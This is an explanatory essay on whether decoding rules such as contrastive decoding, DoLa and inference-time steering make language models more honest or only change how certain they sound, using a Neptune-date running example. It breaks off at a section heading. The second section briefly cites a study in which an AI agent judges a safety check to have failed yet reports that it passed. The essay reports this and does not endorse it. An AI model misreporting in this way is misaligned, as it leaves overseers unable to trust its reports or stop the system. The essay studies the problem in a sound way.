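# Can a decoding rule make a language model more honest, or does it only change how certain the model sounds?

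## Honesty, truthfulness, calibration and hedging

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text. At each step it scores every possible next piece of text, and a separate procedure, the decoding rule, uses those scores to choose one. The usual rules favour pieces with high scores. Researchers have also proposed rules that adjust the scores first, with the aim of making the model state fewer falsehoods. Their evidence for these rules is mostly better results on tests of factual accuracy.

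A better result can have different causes. The model may now state something it already represented, but its score can also rise because it declines more questions, qualifies more of its answers, or answers "no" more often regardless of the question.

The difference between making a model more honest and changing how certain it sounds matters most to people who cannot check its answers. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that judges a required safety check to have failed but reports that it passed. The supervisor has the authority to stop the system but doesn't know there is a reason to. A method that made the report match the agent's judgment would solve this problem, but one that only made the agent sound more careful might produce "the check probably passed", which is almost as misleading.

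### How a model produces an answer

The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Every layer updates the vector at each position, drawing on the positions before it. The vector at one layer and one position is a hidden state. After the last layer, an output head (in essence a large matrix) converts the final hidden state into a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

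$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only the differences between logits count. Adding the same number to all of them changes nothing.

Suppose a model is asked, "In what year did Johann Galle find Neptune with a telescope?" Galle found it in September 1846, but the model gives 80% of its probability to 1845, 15% to 1846, and 5% to other years. This example treats each year as one token, although real models often split a year into several. The logit for 1845 then exceeds the logit for 1846 by ln(80/15), about 1.67.

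The decoding rule then chooses the next token. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest probability, so it gives 1845 every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it gives 1845 about four times in five. The chosen token joins the input, and the model computes the probabilities for the next one.

A single answer therefore leaves out most of what the model computed. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) had a chat model play a student who could get away with lying about a bad grade, and it truthfully answered that it had received a D-. Its probabilities for the grade letter were 39.8% for D, 37.3% for C, 11.6% for B and 11.3% for A. Greedy decoding selected the honest letter by a lead of 2.5 percentage points, and a slightly different rule would have produced a false answer from the same hidden state.

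Researchers use probes to estimate a model's beliefs from its hidden states instead of its answers. A probe is a small classifier. Researchers collect hidden states while the model processes statements they already know to be true or false, train the probe to separate the two, and then apply it to new statements. "Belief" here means what the model represents as true and doesn't imply consciousness. Researchers dispute whether probes estimate it reliably. For the Neptune question, we assume for now that a probe and the output probabilities agree, and that both assign 80% probability to the wrong year.

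### Honest answers and true answers

The standard definitions come from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*. They set out three properties, each a simple implication:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

Honesty guarantees that a system is truthful only if its beliefs are also accurate. The model's answer of "1845" is honest but wrong because it reflects a false belief.

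*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines honesty and truthfulness mathematically. An answer is honest if no other answer has a higher probability given the agent's own model of the world and what it has observed. It is truthful if it gives the actual value. The paper illustrates the difference with two football referees. One trusts linesmen who are mistaken, and makes a wrong call. The other has excellent linesmen but wrongly thinks they have taken bribes, so when they correctly report that a goal was onside, he rules it offside. Both are honest but not truthful, since each announces what he thinks most likely. The first lacked the information, while the second had it and drew the wrong conclusion. Friedl and colleagues note that truthfulness may be too much to ask of an agent with limited knowledge, whereas honesty is always attainable.

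If the model answers "1846", its answer is true but dishonest, because the model represents 1845 as far more likely. A decoding rule that subtracted 2 from the logit for 1845 would be enough to produce this answer. An accuracy test would record the change as an improvement, and it is one for a user who wants the date, but it is not evidence that the model's next answer will reflect what the model represents.

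Zou and colleagues adopt the same distinction and divide untrue answers into capability failures, where the model expresses a mistaken belief, and dishonesty, where it fails to convey the belief it has. Tests of truthfulness usually check only whether the output is correct, so they cannot separate the two or show whether the model believes its correct answers.

This matters when the probe and the output disagree. If the hidden states in the example instead put 80% on 1846 while the output probabilities still put 80% on 1845, correcting "1845" to "1846" makes the model more honest, although the text and the score are the same as before. Zou and colleagues believe that such cases are common. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, the largest LLaMA-2 chat model got 29.9% of multiple-choice questions right under standard scoring. Choosing answers with a direction they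 had extracted from its hidden states raised that to between 65.9% and 69.8%. They attribute most of the gap to dishonesty, but a direction that sorts answer options well may still play little part in how the model answers, so the benchmark figures alone do not show whether dishonesty explains the gap.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that "honest" has no working definition when nobody can tell what a model takes to be true. This is one reason Evans and colleagues would hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, which an evaluator can check against the world. Another is that a system that gains from stating a falsehood could meet a pure honesty standard by coming to believe the falsehood. The first reason applies fully to decoding rules, but the second has less force because these rules don't change the model's weights and so cannot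 train new beliefs into it.

Both standards share a loophole. Evans and colleagues observe that a system that believes nothing and states nothing satisfies all three definitions, so they want developers to aim for informativeness as well, meaning that the system states true things when a user asks about them. Xiao and colleagues face a similar problem. They define an "honesty bug" as an explicit claim that conflicts with the system's own judgment at the time of reporting, in a setting that calls for faithful communication, so a bluff in a game of Werewolf does not count. They exclude implied claims, omissions and differences in confidence. This keeps the definition precise, but it also means that a decoding rule could eliminate every honesty bug by turning dishonest claims into refusals, and the user would still not know what the model judged.

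### Confidence, and the words that express it

The answer "1845" alone doesn't show that the model is only 80% confident in it. Calibration and hedging both deal with this uncertainty, and they are easy to confuse.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A perfectly calibrated model could still make the Neptune error, since one in five of those answers should be wrong. Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers and can be of almost no use for judging any one of them. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to everything and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from its confidence which answers to doubt. It lacks discrimination,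 the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

Faithful uncertainty compares the wording of an answer with the model's own confidence in it, and leaves the facts out. The definition comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*. They split a response into its separate assertions and give each one two numbers between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to the assertion, judging from the response alone. Hedges such as "probably" or "I think" lower it. Confidence is the model's own, which they estimate by asking the same question again, 20 times in their experiments, and taking the share of new answers that do not contradict the first. The faithfulness of a response with $n$ assertions is then

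$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\,\mathrm{decisiveness}_i - \mathrm{confidence}_i\,\right|$$

so that needless hedging and missing hedges both cost points.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 80% to 1845 and 15% to 1846, the correct year. Suppose also that readers take "probably" to mean 80% and a flat statement to mean certainty. The answer "Probably 1845" then has a faithfulness of 1, despite naming the wrong year, because its wording matches the model's confidence. Plain "1845" scores 0.8, and plain "1846" scores only 0.15, even though it is correct.

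The score can mislead when used to compare decoding rules, because it estimates confidence by resampling the model's outputs, which depend on the rule. If a rule sharpened the probabilities until all 20 samples came back as 1845, the estimated confidence would rise to 1 and the unhedged answer would look perfectly faithful, even though the hidden states had not changed. A fair comparison has to estimate confidence with ordinary sampling, or by some other means, and use the same estimate for every rule.

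A model that puts "probably" in front of every answer would also say "Probably 1845" when asked about Neptune, and it would also score 1, so a single response can't show whether a hedge reports the model's confidence or is only a habit of style. The difference appears only with other questions. When this model gives 99% to Paris as the capital of France, it still answers "Probably Paris" and scores 0.81. When it is split evenly between two candidates, it says "probably" again and scores 0.7. If it is right 80% of the time overall, its hedges are still well calibrated.

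Yona and colleagues (2026) raise this worry about training, where a model might learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure, without drawing on its internal state. They still think faithful hedging is a more promising goal than eliminating every error, because it requires only that the wording track a signal already present inside the model. Eliminating every error would require the model to know which of its beliefs are false, and they doubt that models can. They regard an error with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis for the user to consider. The model would still make some errors with full confidence, which they call "honest mistakes" and which only more knowledge can fix.

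A change of tone can therefore be a real gain. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) presents a fine-tuning method with this aim. It estimates the model's confidence in an assertion, looks up a matching hedge, and trains the model to add that hedge without changing its distribution over the asserted content. The method uses training rather than decoding, but the principle is general. A model can keep giving the same dates while expressing its confidence in them more accurately.

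The habitual "probably" is a different kind of fault, and Harry Frankfurt's account in *On Bullshit* (1986) fits it fairly well. Frankfurt distinguishes the liar, who needs a view of the truth in order to steer people away from it, from the bullshitter, who does not care what is true and may turn out to be right. The bullshitter's statement is faulty because of how he came to make it, like a counterfeit identical to the original. A model is right in this way if it correctly answers "1846" because the user mentioned that year, and would have answered "1851" if the user had mentioned that instead. Frankfurt was writing about people with motives to hide, and it is doubtful how much of that applies to a language model. The observable part does apply, which is that the statement would have been the same whatever the speaker believed. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes a Bullshit Index to measure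 this indifference.

Frankfurt also remarks that people cannot avoid bullshit when they have to talk about things they do not understand. Ordinary decoding puts a model in much the same position, because the rule has to pick a token at every step, even when the probabilities are almost equal.

### "I don't know" as the honest answer

*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) offers a rival definition, drawn from the Analects of Confucius. An honest model answers when it knows the answer and admits when it doesn't. An appropriate "I don't know" is then itself an honest act, whereas Evans and colleagues would see only the absence of a false or insincere statement.

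To judge whether a model is honest, one has to decide what it knows. Yang and colleagues infer this from the model's answers because they consider its internal workings too hard to interpret. In one version of their method, they sample several responses to a question and count it as known if the share of correct responses reaches a threshold. A model responds honestly if it answers a known question correctly or declines to answer an unknown one.

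On the Neptune question, the model gives the correct year, 1846, in 15% of samples and 1845 in 80%. With any threshold above 0.15, this rule treats the question as unknown and counts only "I don't know" as honest. "1845" and "Probably 1845" fail because the year is wrong, and "1846" fails because it is a lucky guess. If the model instead gave the correct year in 80% of samples, the question would count as known and "I don't know" would be a fault, even though the model's confidence is 80% in both cases and it may have no internal sign that distinguishes them. This definition of honesty therefore depends on the facts as well as on the model, which makes it closer to truthfulness than its name suggests.

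Yang and colleagues' honesty score has the practical virtue of penalizing excessive refusal. They compute a prudence score, roughly the share of questions beyond the model's knowledge that it declines, and an over-conservativeness score, the share of questions the model used to get right that it now declines. The honesty score is the average of the prudence score and one minus the over-conservativeness score. A model that refuses everything scores 1 on both measures and a model that never refuses scores 0 on both, so each gets an honesty score of 0.5. A decoding rule therefore gains nothing by refusing every question. To score above 0.5, it has to decline a larger share of the questions beyond the model's knowledge than of those the model used to get right.

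How many correct answers a model must withhold to reduce its errors depends on discrimination, its ability to assign higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong on 25% of questions and gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 71% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers meant losing 52% of the correct ones. When discrimination was 85%, the loss was still about 28%. Published discrimination results for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 71% and 85%. Yona and colleagues argue that many claimed reductions in falsehoods come from giving fewer answers, without improving the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

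Some evaluations combine different views of honesty. *BeHonest* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives separate scores for self-knowledge in the Confucian sense (recognizing what one does and doesn't know), non-deceptiveness, and consistency across different wordings of a question. This is useful because a decoding rule that made a model refuse more often could raise its rate of admitting ignorance without making it less likely to deceive.

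### What would count as success

The table shows that the scores for the possible answers to the Neptune question depend heavily on the definition of honesty. It assumes, as before, that the model believes 1845 with 80% confidence, that readers take "probably" to mean 80%, and that the threshold for knowledge is above 0.15.

| Answer | Right year? | The model's best guess? | Faithfulness | Honest by the rule of Yang and colleagues? |
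|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1845" | No | Yes | 0.80 | No |
| "1846" | Yes | No | 0.15 | No |
| "Probably 1845", hedged to fit | No | Yes | 1.00 | No |
| "Probably 1845", from a model that always hedges | No | Yes | 1.00 here, lower elsewhere | No |
| "I don't know" | No year given | No guess given | Undefined | Yes |

A decoding rule that corrects "1845" to "1846" makes the model more truthful, but it makes the model more honest only if the hidden states already favoured 1846. A rule that changes "1845" to "Probably 1845" does not make the model more truthful, or more honest in the sense of reporting its best guess, but it improves faithful uncertainty if the hedging tracks the model's confidence across questions. A rule that produces "I don't know" makes the model more honest on the Confucian view if it does so on questions the model would otherwise get wrong.

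A decoding rule that changes how certain a model sounds may also make it more honest. It seems best to reserve "honesty" for agreement between what a model asserts and what it believes, and to count a hedge or a refusal toward honesty only when it depends on the model's own confidence. Testing whether a decoding rule makes a model more honest then requires evidence, for the same question, of what the model represents, what it asserts, and how firmly it asserts it. An accuracy benchmark only records what the model asserts and compares it with the facts.

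## How the main decoding rules work

Whether a decoding rule can bring a model's answers closer to its beliefs depends on what information the rule uses and what it can change. Ordinary rules use only the model's final scores. Researchers have proposed rules for truthfulness that also use other information, such as a weaker model's scores, an earlier layer's prediction, or the model's assessment of its own answer.

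### Greedy decoding, temperature and sampling

Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token, needs only the logits, because the softmax function preserves their order.

Sampling rules usually have a temperature setting $T$, which divides the logits before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 widens the differences between the tokens' probabilities, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. In the Neptune example, the model gave 80% to 1845, 15% to 1846 and 5% to all other years, which are treated here as one token. At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 96%, 3% and less than 1%. At a temperature of 2, they become about 59%, 26% and 15%. The year 1845 remains the most likely at every temperature.

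Other rules cut off the unlikely tokens before sampling. *EMTeC* (2024), a collection of eye movements on machine-written text, defines two of them. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold $p$. With $p$ at 0.9, the Neptune model keeps 1845 and 1846, which together have 95% of the probability, and rescales them to 84% and 16%. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p sampling because a fixed $k$ suits some steps and not others. The top-p set can shrink to one token when the probability is concentrated and grow to around a thousand when it is spread out.

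All of these rules use only the final logits. They change how often the model gives its second choice, but they can't make 1846 more likely than 1845.

### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding can change the order. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, developed it to make long passages less repetitive and more coherent, and did not present it as a method for honesty. It runs two models on the same text: a large "expert" and a small "amateur", usually from the same family. One of their pairs has 13 billion and 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Both models tend to repeat themselves and drift off topic, but the amateur does so more. A token that the expert favours much more strongly than the amateur is therefore more likely to reflect something only the larger model has learned. The score for a token $x$ is the logarithm of the ratio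 between the two probabilities:

$$\text{score}(x) = \log \frac{p_{\text{expert}}(x)}{p_{\text{amateur}}(x)}$$

In one illustration of contrastive decoding, greedy decoding from the expert model keeps repeating "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" from earlier in the text. The expert gives the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 10%, but contrastive decoding scores it well above the repeated words because the amateur model gives it a much lower probability.

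The ratio alone is a poor way to choose tokens because it ignores how probable they are. In the same context, the expert gives the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of about 3 in a billion and the amateur gives it 8 in 100 trillion, so it scores 10.6, well above "1961". The ratio can also give easily predicted tokens too low a score. After "unic", both models give about 99% to the fragment that completes "unicorn", so its score is close to zero and a bad continuation can score higher.

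Li and colleagues deal with both failures through a plausibility constraint. It keeps only tokens whose probability under the expert is at least a fraction $\beta$ of the top token's probability:

$$\mathcal{V}_{\text{head}} = \{x : p_{\text{expert}}(x) \ge \beta \max_w p_{\text{expert}}(w)\}$$

They set the cut-off $\beta$ to 0.1, and most later methods have copied this value. "NetMessage" falls far below it. When the expert gives one token a probability above about 91%, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so only one candidate is left and the subtraction has no effect. The constraint therefore limits contrastive decoding to steps where the expert is at least somewhat uncertain.

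For the Neptune question, the cut-off is 8%, so only 1845 and 1846 remain. Suppose an amateur gives 90% to 1845 and 5% to 1846. The scores are then −0.12 for 1845 and 1.10 for 1846, and the answer changes to 1846, the correct year. If the expert's logits stay the same but the amateur gives 60% to 1845 and 30% to 1846, the scores are 0.29 for 1845 and −0.69 for 1846, and the answer stays at 1845.

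Li and colleagues choose tokens with beam search, which keeps several partial texts at each step (five in their experiments) and extends the best-scoring ones. They also adjust the amateur to bring out the faults they want to subtract, by changing its temperature or giving it only the end of the prompt. If the amateur gave every token the same probability, the rule would just maximize the expert's probability.

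The method uses the output probabilities of two models to change the scores used to pick the next token. It doesn't use either model's hidden states.

### DoLa

DoLa, short for "Decoding by Contrasting Layers", replaces the amateur with an earlier layer of the same model. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) designed it specifically to reduce false statements. They had looked at how the predictions of LLaMA-7B, an open model with 32 layers, change from layer to layer. When the model named the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few layers, while its predictions for words such as "was" and "the", or for words copied from the question, had settled by the middle layers. They suggest that the late layers add factual knowledge, and that contrasting them with an earlier layer could amplify it.

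For each new token, DoLa takes four steps:

1. It passes the hidden states of several early layers through the output head, which normally receives only the last one. Each early layer $j$ then gives its own prediction $q_j$, the one the model would make if it stopped there. Reading a middle layer in this way is known as the logit lens. It can work without extra training because each layer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so the hidden states change gradually.
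2. It compares each early prediction with the final prediction $q_N$ and selects the layer $M$ that differs most. The measure of difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. If $R$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$, the divergence between them is
$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{R(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{R(x)}$$
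3. It applies the plausibility constraint to the final prediction, with the cut-off at 0.1, and gives each remaining token the score $\log(q_N/q_M)$.
4. It turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax and picks a token from them, greedily or by sampling.

Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington State, which is Olympia, although Seattle is better known. In their figure, the probability of "Seattle" stays about the same through the layers while that of "Olympia" rises. The example below uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic, with four possible tokens and two candidate layers.

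| Token | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Final layer | Log ratio, final to layer 16 | Probability under DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 22% |
| Olympia | 12% | 28% | 40% | 1.20 | 74% |
| Spokane | 37% | 19% | 6% | −1.82 | 4% |
| Tacoma | 1% | 3% | 4% | 1.39 | 0% (below the cut-off) |

Greedy decoding would output "Seattle". DoLa selects layer 16 because it diverges more from the final layer (0.107) than layer 24 does (0.023). It then compares each candidate's final-layer probability with its layer-16 probability. Tacoma has the highest ratio, but DoLa excludes it because its final-layer probability is below the cut-off of 5%, a tenth of Seattle's 50%. Olympia has the highest ratio of the remaining candidates, so DoLa picks it.

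This calculation doesn't depend on which city is the capital. If Spokane had risen from 12% to 40% while Olympia fell from 37% to 6%, DoLa would have chosen Spokane. DoLa favors answers whose probability rises in the later layers, so it helps only if true answers tend to follow that pattern.

DoLa also requires choosing some settings. Chuang and colleagues divide the layers into two to four groups, depending on the model's size, and use a validation set (questions set aside for tuning) to decide which group to draw the early layer from. The higher group worked best for short factual answers, and the lowest for long passages and step-by-step reasoning. They also apply a repetition penalty of 1.2 during text generation, because DoLa sometimes repeats earlier sentences.

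Unlike ordinary contrastive decoding, DoLa uses the model's hidden states, but only through the output head, which keeps what is relevant to the next token. A probe can test for a property such as truth in any direction of the hidden state, including directions that barely affect the early prediction. DoLa can't use those directions, and like the other contrastive rules it changes only the final scores.

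### Contrastive rules for images

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. An encoder converts the picture into a series of vectors, called image tokens, and the language model processes them together with the text. These models often describe objects that aren't in the picture. One suspected cause is that they rely too much on which objects usually appear together, such as forks and dining tables. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still lists contrastive decoding as one of the effective tools against these errors.

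Here the amateur is generally the same model with worse information about the picture. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, put three well-known versions under a common formula:

$$z_{\text{contrast}} = (1+\alpha)\, z_{\text{expert}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{amateur}}$$

Here $z$ is a token's logit and $\alpha$ is the strength of the contrast. At the usual setting of 1, the result is the expert's logit plus the gap between expert and amateur, whereas the log-ratio score of Li and colleagues is the gap alone. In the common formula, a token can outrank the expert's top choice only if its gap is large enough to make up for its lower expert logit.

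*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that gives the amateur a copy of the picture with random noise added. Its example is a picture of a black banana among other fruit. As the noise increases, the model puts less probability on "black" and more on "yellow" and "green", the colours that would be likely from text alone. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the logits are 2.0 for "yellow" and 1.5 for "black" with the clear picture, and 2.5 and 0 with the noisy one. With $\alpha$ at 1, the contrast gives yellow 2 × 2.0 − 2.5 = 1.5 and black 2 × 1.5 − 0 = 3.0, so the answer becomes "black".

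Instruction contrastive decoding leaves the picture alone and adds a misleading role to the prompt, such as "You are a confused object detector." In Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, this instruction goes to the module that combines picture and text, and makes the model more likely to name objects that are absent. Their own formula is $z_{\text{expert}} - \lambda z_{\text{amateur}}$. It is closer to the common one than it looks, because

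$$(1+\alpha)\, z_{\text{expert}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{amateur}} = (1+\alpha)\left(z_{\text{expert}} - \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\, z_{\text{amateur}}\right)$$

With $\alpha$ at 1, the common formula makes the same greedy choice as theirs does with $\lambda$ at 0.5. Its differences between logits are twice as large, which has the same effect on sampling as halving the temperature.

*Self-Introspective Decoding* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) ranks the image tokens by how much attention they receive in an early layer, meaning how heavily the model draws on them at that point. The amateur then runs the remaining layers with only the lowest-ranked image tokens, while the picture and the prompt stay the same. If the question is about a cup in the foreground, those tokens show mostly background. This takes less computation than a second full run because the amateur skips the early layers and has fewer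 tokens to process.

All three versions use the plausibility constraint. It can change the output even under greedy decoding, since without it a greedy choice by log ratio would have produced "NetMessage". Huo and colleagues' statement that the constraint has no effect under greedy decoding therefore can't be true in general.

Each rule combines only the final logits from a normal run and a disturbed run of one model. The disturbance changes the hidden states of the second run, called the amateur, sometimes heavily, but it does not affect the normal run.

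### Adding to the scores

A rule can also add scores computed from trusted answers. *CAAD* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2025) starts with a small set of questions and answers known to be true. It cuts the answers into overlapping stretches of eight tokens and stores the logits the model produced for the token after each stretch. While the model writes a new answer, the method finds the ten stored stretches most similar to the latest eight tokens, averages their logits with more weight on the closer matches, and adds half of the result to the model's own logits. This adds outside information about which answers people have marked as true, so a better answer may come from the examples rather than from anything the model already represented about the question.

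The simplest correction adds a constant to a logit. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Greedy decoding between YES and NO gives YES whenever the margin (the logit for YES minus the logit for NO) is above zero. The correction replaces zero with a fitted number $\tau$, which is the same as subtracting $\tau$ from the logit for YES on every question.

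Villuri and colleagues fitted $\tau$ on 29 of their 30 types of logical argument, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each type. For their smallest model, $\tau$ was about 2.93. They could also set the threshold without the correct answers by using the median margin, because they knew that half of the conclusions were valid.

Suppose four questions have margins of 5.1, 3.6, 2.4 and 1.2. The uncorrected model answers YES to all of them, and the corrected model answers YES only to the first two. The correction moves every margin by the same amount, so their order stays the same and no constant could produce YES for the third question and NO for the second. This threshold shift can correct a general tendency to say YES, but it relies on the existing margins to distinguish one question from another.

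Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, extend the idea to three answers. They score each answer $y$ to a question $x$ by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, and then add an offset $c_y$ that is the same for every question:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_y \left[ s_y(x) + c_y \right]$$

Only the differences between offsets matter, so the method fixes one at zero and fits the other two. Without using answer labels, it searches for offsets that make each answer come up as often as it should, for instance a third of the time each. In one example, the scores are −6.18 for "false", −5.89 for "true" and −3.49 for "unknown", so the model answers "unknown". Adding offsets of 1.55 to "false" and 3.25 to "true" raises their scores to −4.63 and −2.64, so the model gives the correct answer, "true".

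Contrastive decoding recomputes its adjustment at every step instead of using a constant, so it can in principle change one answer and leave a similar one alone. If the adjustment turned out to be nearly the same for every question, contrastive decoding would only shift a threshold, and it would take more computation than shifting the threshold directly.

### Choosing among whole answers

The rules so far act on one token at a time or on a fixed set of short answers. Another approach lets the model write several complete answers and then picks one with a separate scorer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, collect one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1 for each question. They compare scorers that use different information:

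- The probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. Since this product shrinks with every token, they also use a version that corrects for length.
- The probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.
- A probe that predicts from the model's hidden states whether the answer is correct. It learns this from other questions whose answers have been checked.

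The first two rely on output probabilities. The probe lets selection use information in the hidden states that never reaches the output head, which none of the token-level rules above can do. But selection can only choose from the proposed answers. If 1846 has a 15% chance in each sample, ten samples include it at least once about 80% of the time. An answer with a chance of 1 in 10,000 appears in fewer than a tenth of 1,000-sample sets, and even a perfect scorer can't select it from the rest.

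Equilibrium ranking also compares whole answers, but it looks for ones on which two uses of the same model agree. A model can generate an answer or judge one it is given. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the two often conflict, and treats the conflict as a cooperative game between a "generator" and a "discriminator".

The game begins by randomly choosing whether the generator should give a correct or an incorrect answer. The generator then picks an answer from a fixed list, which contains either the options of a multiple-choice question or a set of sampled answers. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses whether it was meant to be correct, and both players score 1 if the guess is right. The players' starting strategies come from the language model's probabilities. The generator's prompt ends in "Answer:" when it should be correct and "Incorrect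 Answer:" when it should not. An answer that is likely after both prompts gets little credit, as does a token in contrastive decoding when the expert and amateur models both give it high probability.

Agreement alone would not be enough. Asked where Barack Obama was born, the players could score perfectly by treating "Nairobi" as correct and "Honolulu" as incorrect. Jacob and colleagues therefore penalize each player for moving away from its starting strategy. The generator's probability for answer $y$, given the instruction $v$ (correct or incorrect), is updated in each round $t$ as follows:

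$$\pi_G^{(t+1)}(y \mid v) \propto \exp\left\{\frac{Q_G^{(t)}(y \mid v) + \lambda \log \pi_G^{(1)}(y \mid v)}{1/(\eta t) + \lambda}\right\}$$

Here $\pi_G^{(1)}$ is the generator's starting strategy, and $Q_G$ is half the average probability that the discriminator has assigned to $v$ given $y$ so far. The constant $\lambda$ controls how strongly the generator is held to its starting strategy, and $\eta$ controls how fast it learns. The discriminator follows the same rule with the roles reversed. Jacob and colleagues set all these constants to 0.1 and run 5,000 rounds.

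By then the term $1/(\eta t)$ is negligible, so the generator's final probability for an answer is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{5d}$, where $d$ is the discriminator's average probability for $v$. Suppose the generator starts with 60% on 1845 and 40% on 1846 as the correct answer, and the discriminator's average is 0.3 for 1845 and 0.7 for 1846. The generator ends with about 83% on 1846. Finally, the method ranks the answers by either player's probabilities and returns the top one.

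Equilibrium ranking uses only the model's output probabilities from several prompts, and it changes only the ranking of the listed answers. If the model both produces a false answer and judges it correct, that answer ranks first.

### Activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's hidden states, so it is not a decoding rule, although researchers often compare the two. The best-known version for truthfulness is *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI), by Li, Patel and colleagues (2023). ITI acts on attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier positions in the text. Each layer has many heads, and each head adds to the hidden state.

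The researchers first trained a separate probe on the output of every head, using 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, each marked true or false. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. The researchers kept the heads with the most accurate probes and, for each one, found a direction $\theta$ that separates true from false answers, such as the direction from the average output for false answers to the average for true ones. They also measured $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the head's output along $\theta$.

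While the model writes, ITI pushes the output of each selected head along its direction. Let $x$ be the hidden state that enters a layer and $a_h$ the output of head $h$, a shorter vector that a matrix $W_h$ converts back to the size of the hidden state. The attention step then becomes

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \sum_h W_h \,(a_h + \alpha \sigma_h \theta_h)$$

For every token, the method adds the term $\alpha\sigma\theta$ after the attention operation and before the conversion back, where $\alpha$ now sets the strength of the push. The term is zero for heads that were not selected.

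ITI adds the same vector for every question, but it does so before later layers whose operations are not linear, so the vector can have a large effect on one question and almost none on another. Adding it to the last hidden state, immediately before the output head, would move each logit by a fixed amount, which would be another threshold shift. ITI may also change what the model represents about the question, in which case a more truthful answer would not show that the model had become more willing to report its original belief. The token still has to be chosen by a decoding rule, and ITI works with any decoding rule.

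## What follows from where a decoding rule acts

No decoding rule alters the computation that produces the hidden states in a model's normal run, even if the rule needs extra runs or prompts. This limits how a rule can affect the model's beliefs and determines what evidence could show that a rule makes the model more honest.

### Before the answer, no rule changes a probe reading

Write $x_{1:t}$ for the first $t$ tokens of a text and $\theta$ for the model's weights. Because each position draws only on itself and on earlier ones, the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ depends on the text only through its first $t$ tokens, a property that Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, state formally:

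$$h_{\ell,t} = F_\ell(x_{1:t};\, \theta)$$

A probe $g$ turns this hidden state into a reading, $b_t = g(h_{\ell,t})$. The decoding rule $D$ comes in only afterwards, when it picks the next token from the logits $z_t$ and anything else it uses, such as an amateur's logits:

$$x_{t+1} = D(z_t, \dots)$$

If the prompt has $n$ tokens, then for any two rules $D$ and $D'$

$$b_t^{D} = b_t^{D'} \quad \text{for every } t \le n.$$

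A probe gives the same reading up to the start of the answer whether the model then uses greedy decoding, sampling or DoLa. If the probe assigns 80% probability to 1845 at the end of the Neptune question, that reading stays the same whichever year the model outputs.

The same holds at every later position if the text is the same. Researchers could let a model write an answer with DoLa, then feed the finished text back with DoLa switched off, and the probe readings would be identical apart from rounding errors. Many multiple-choice benchmarks only score answers that are already written, so a decoding rule changes no probe readings on them. Activation steering can change the readings even when the text is the same, because it changes $F_\ell$ itself.

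### How a rule can influence later readings

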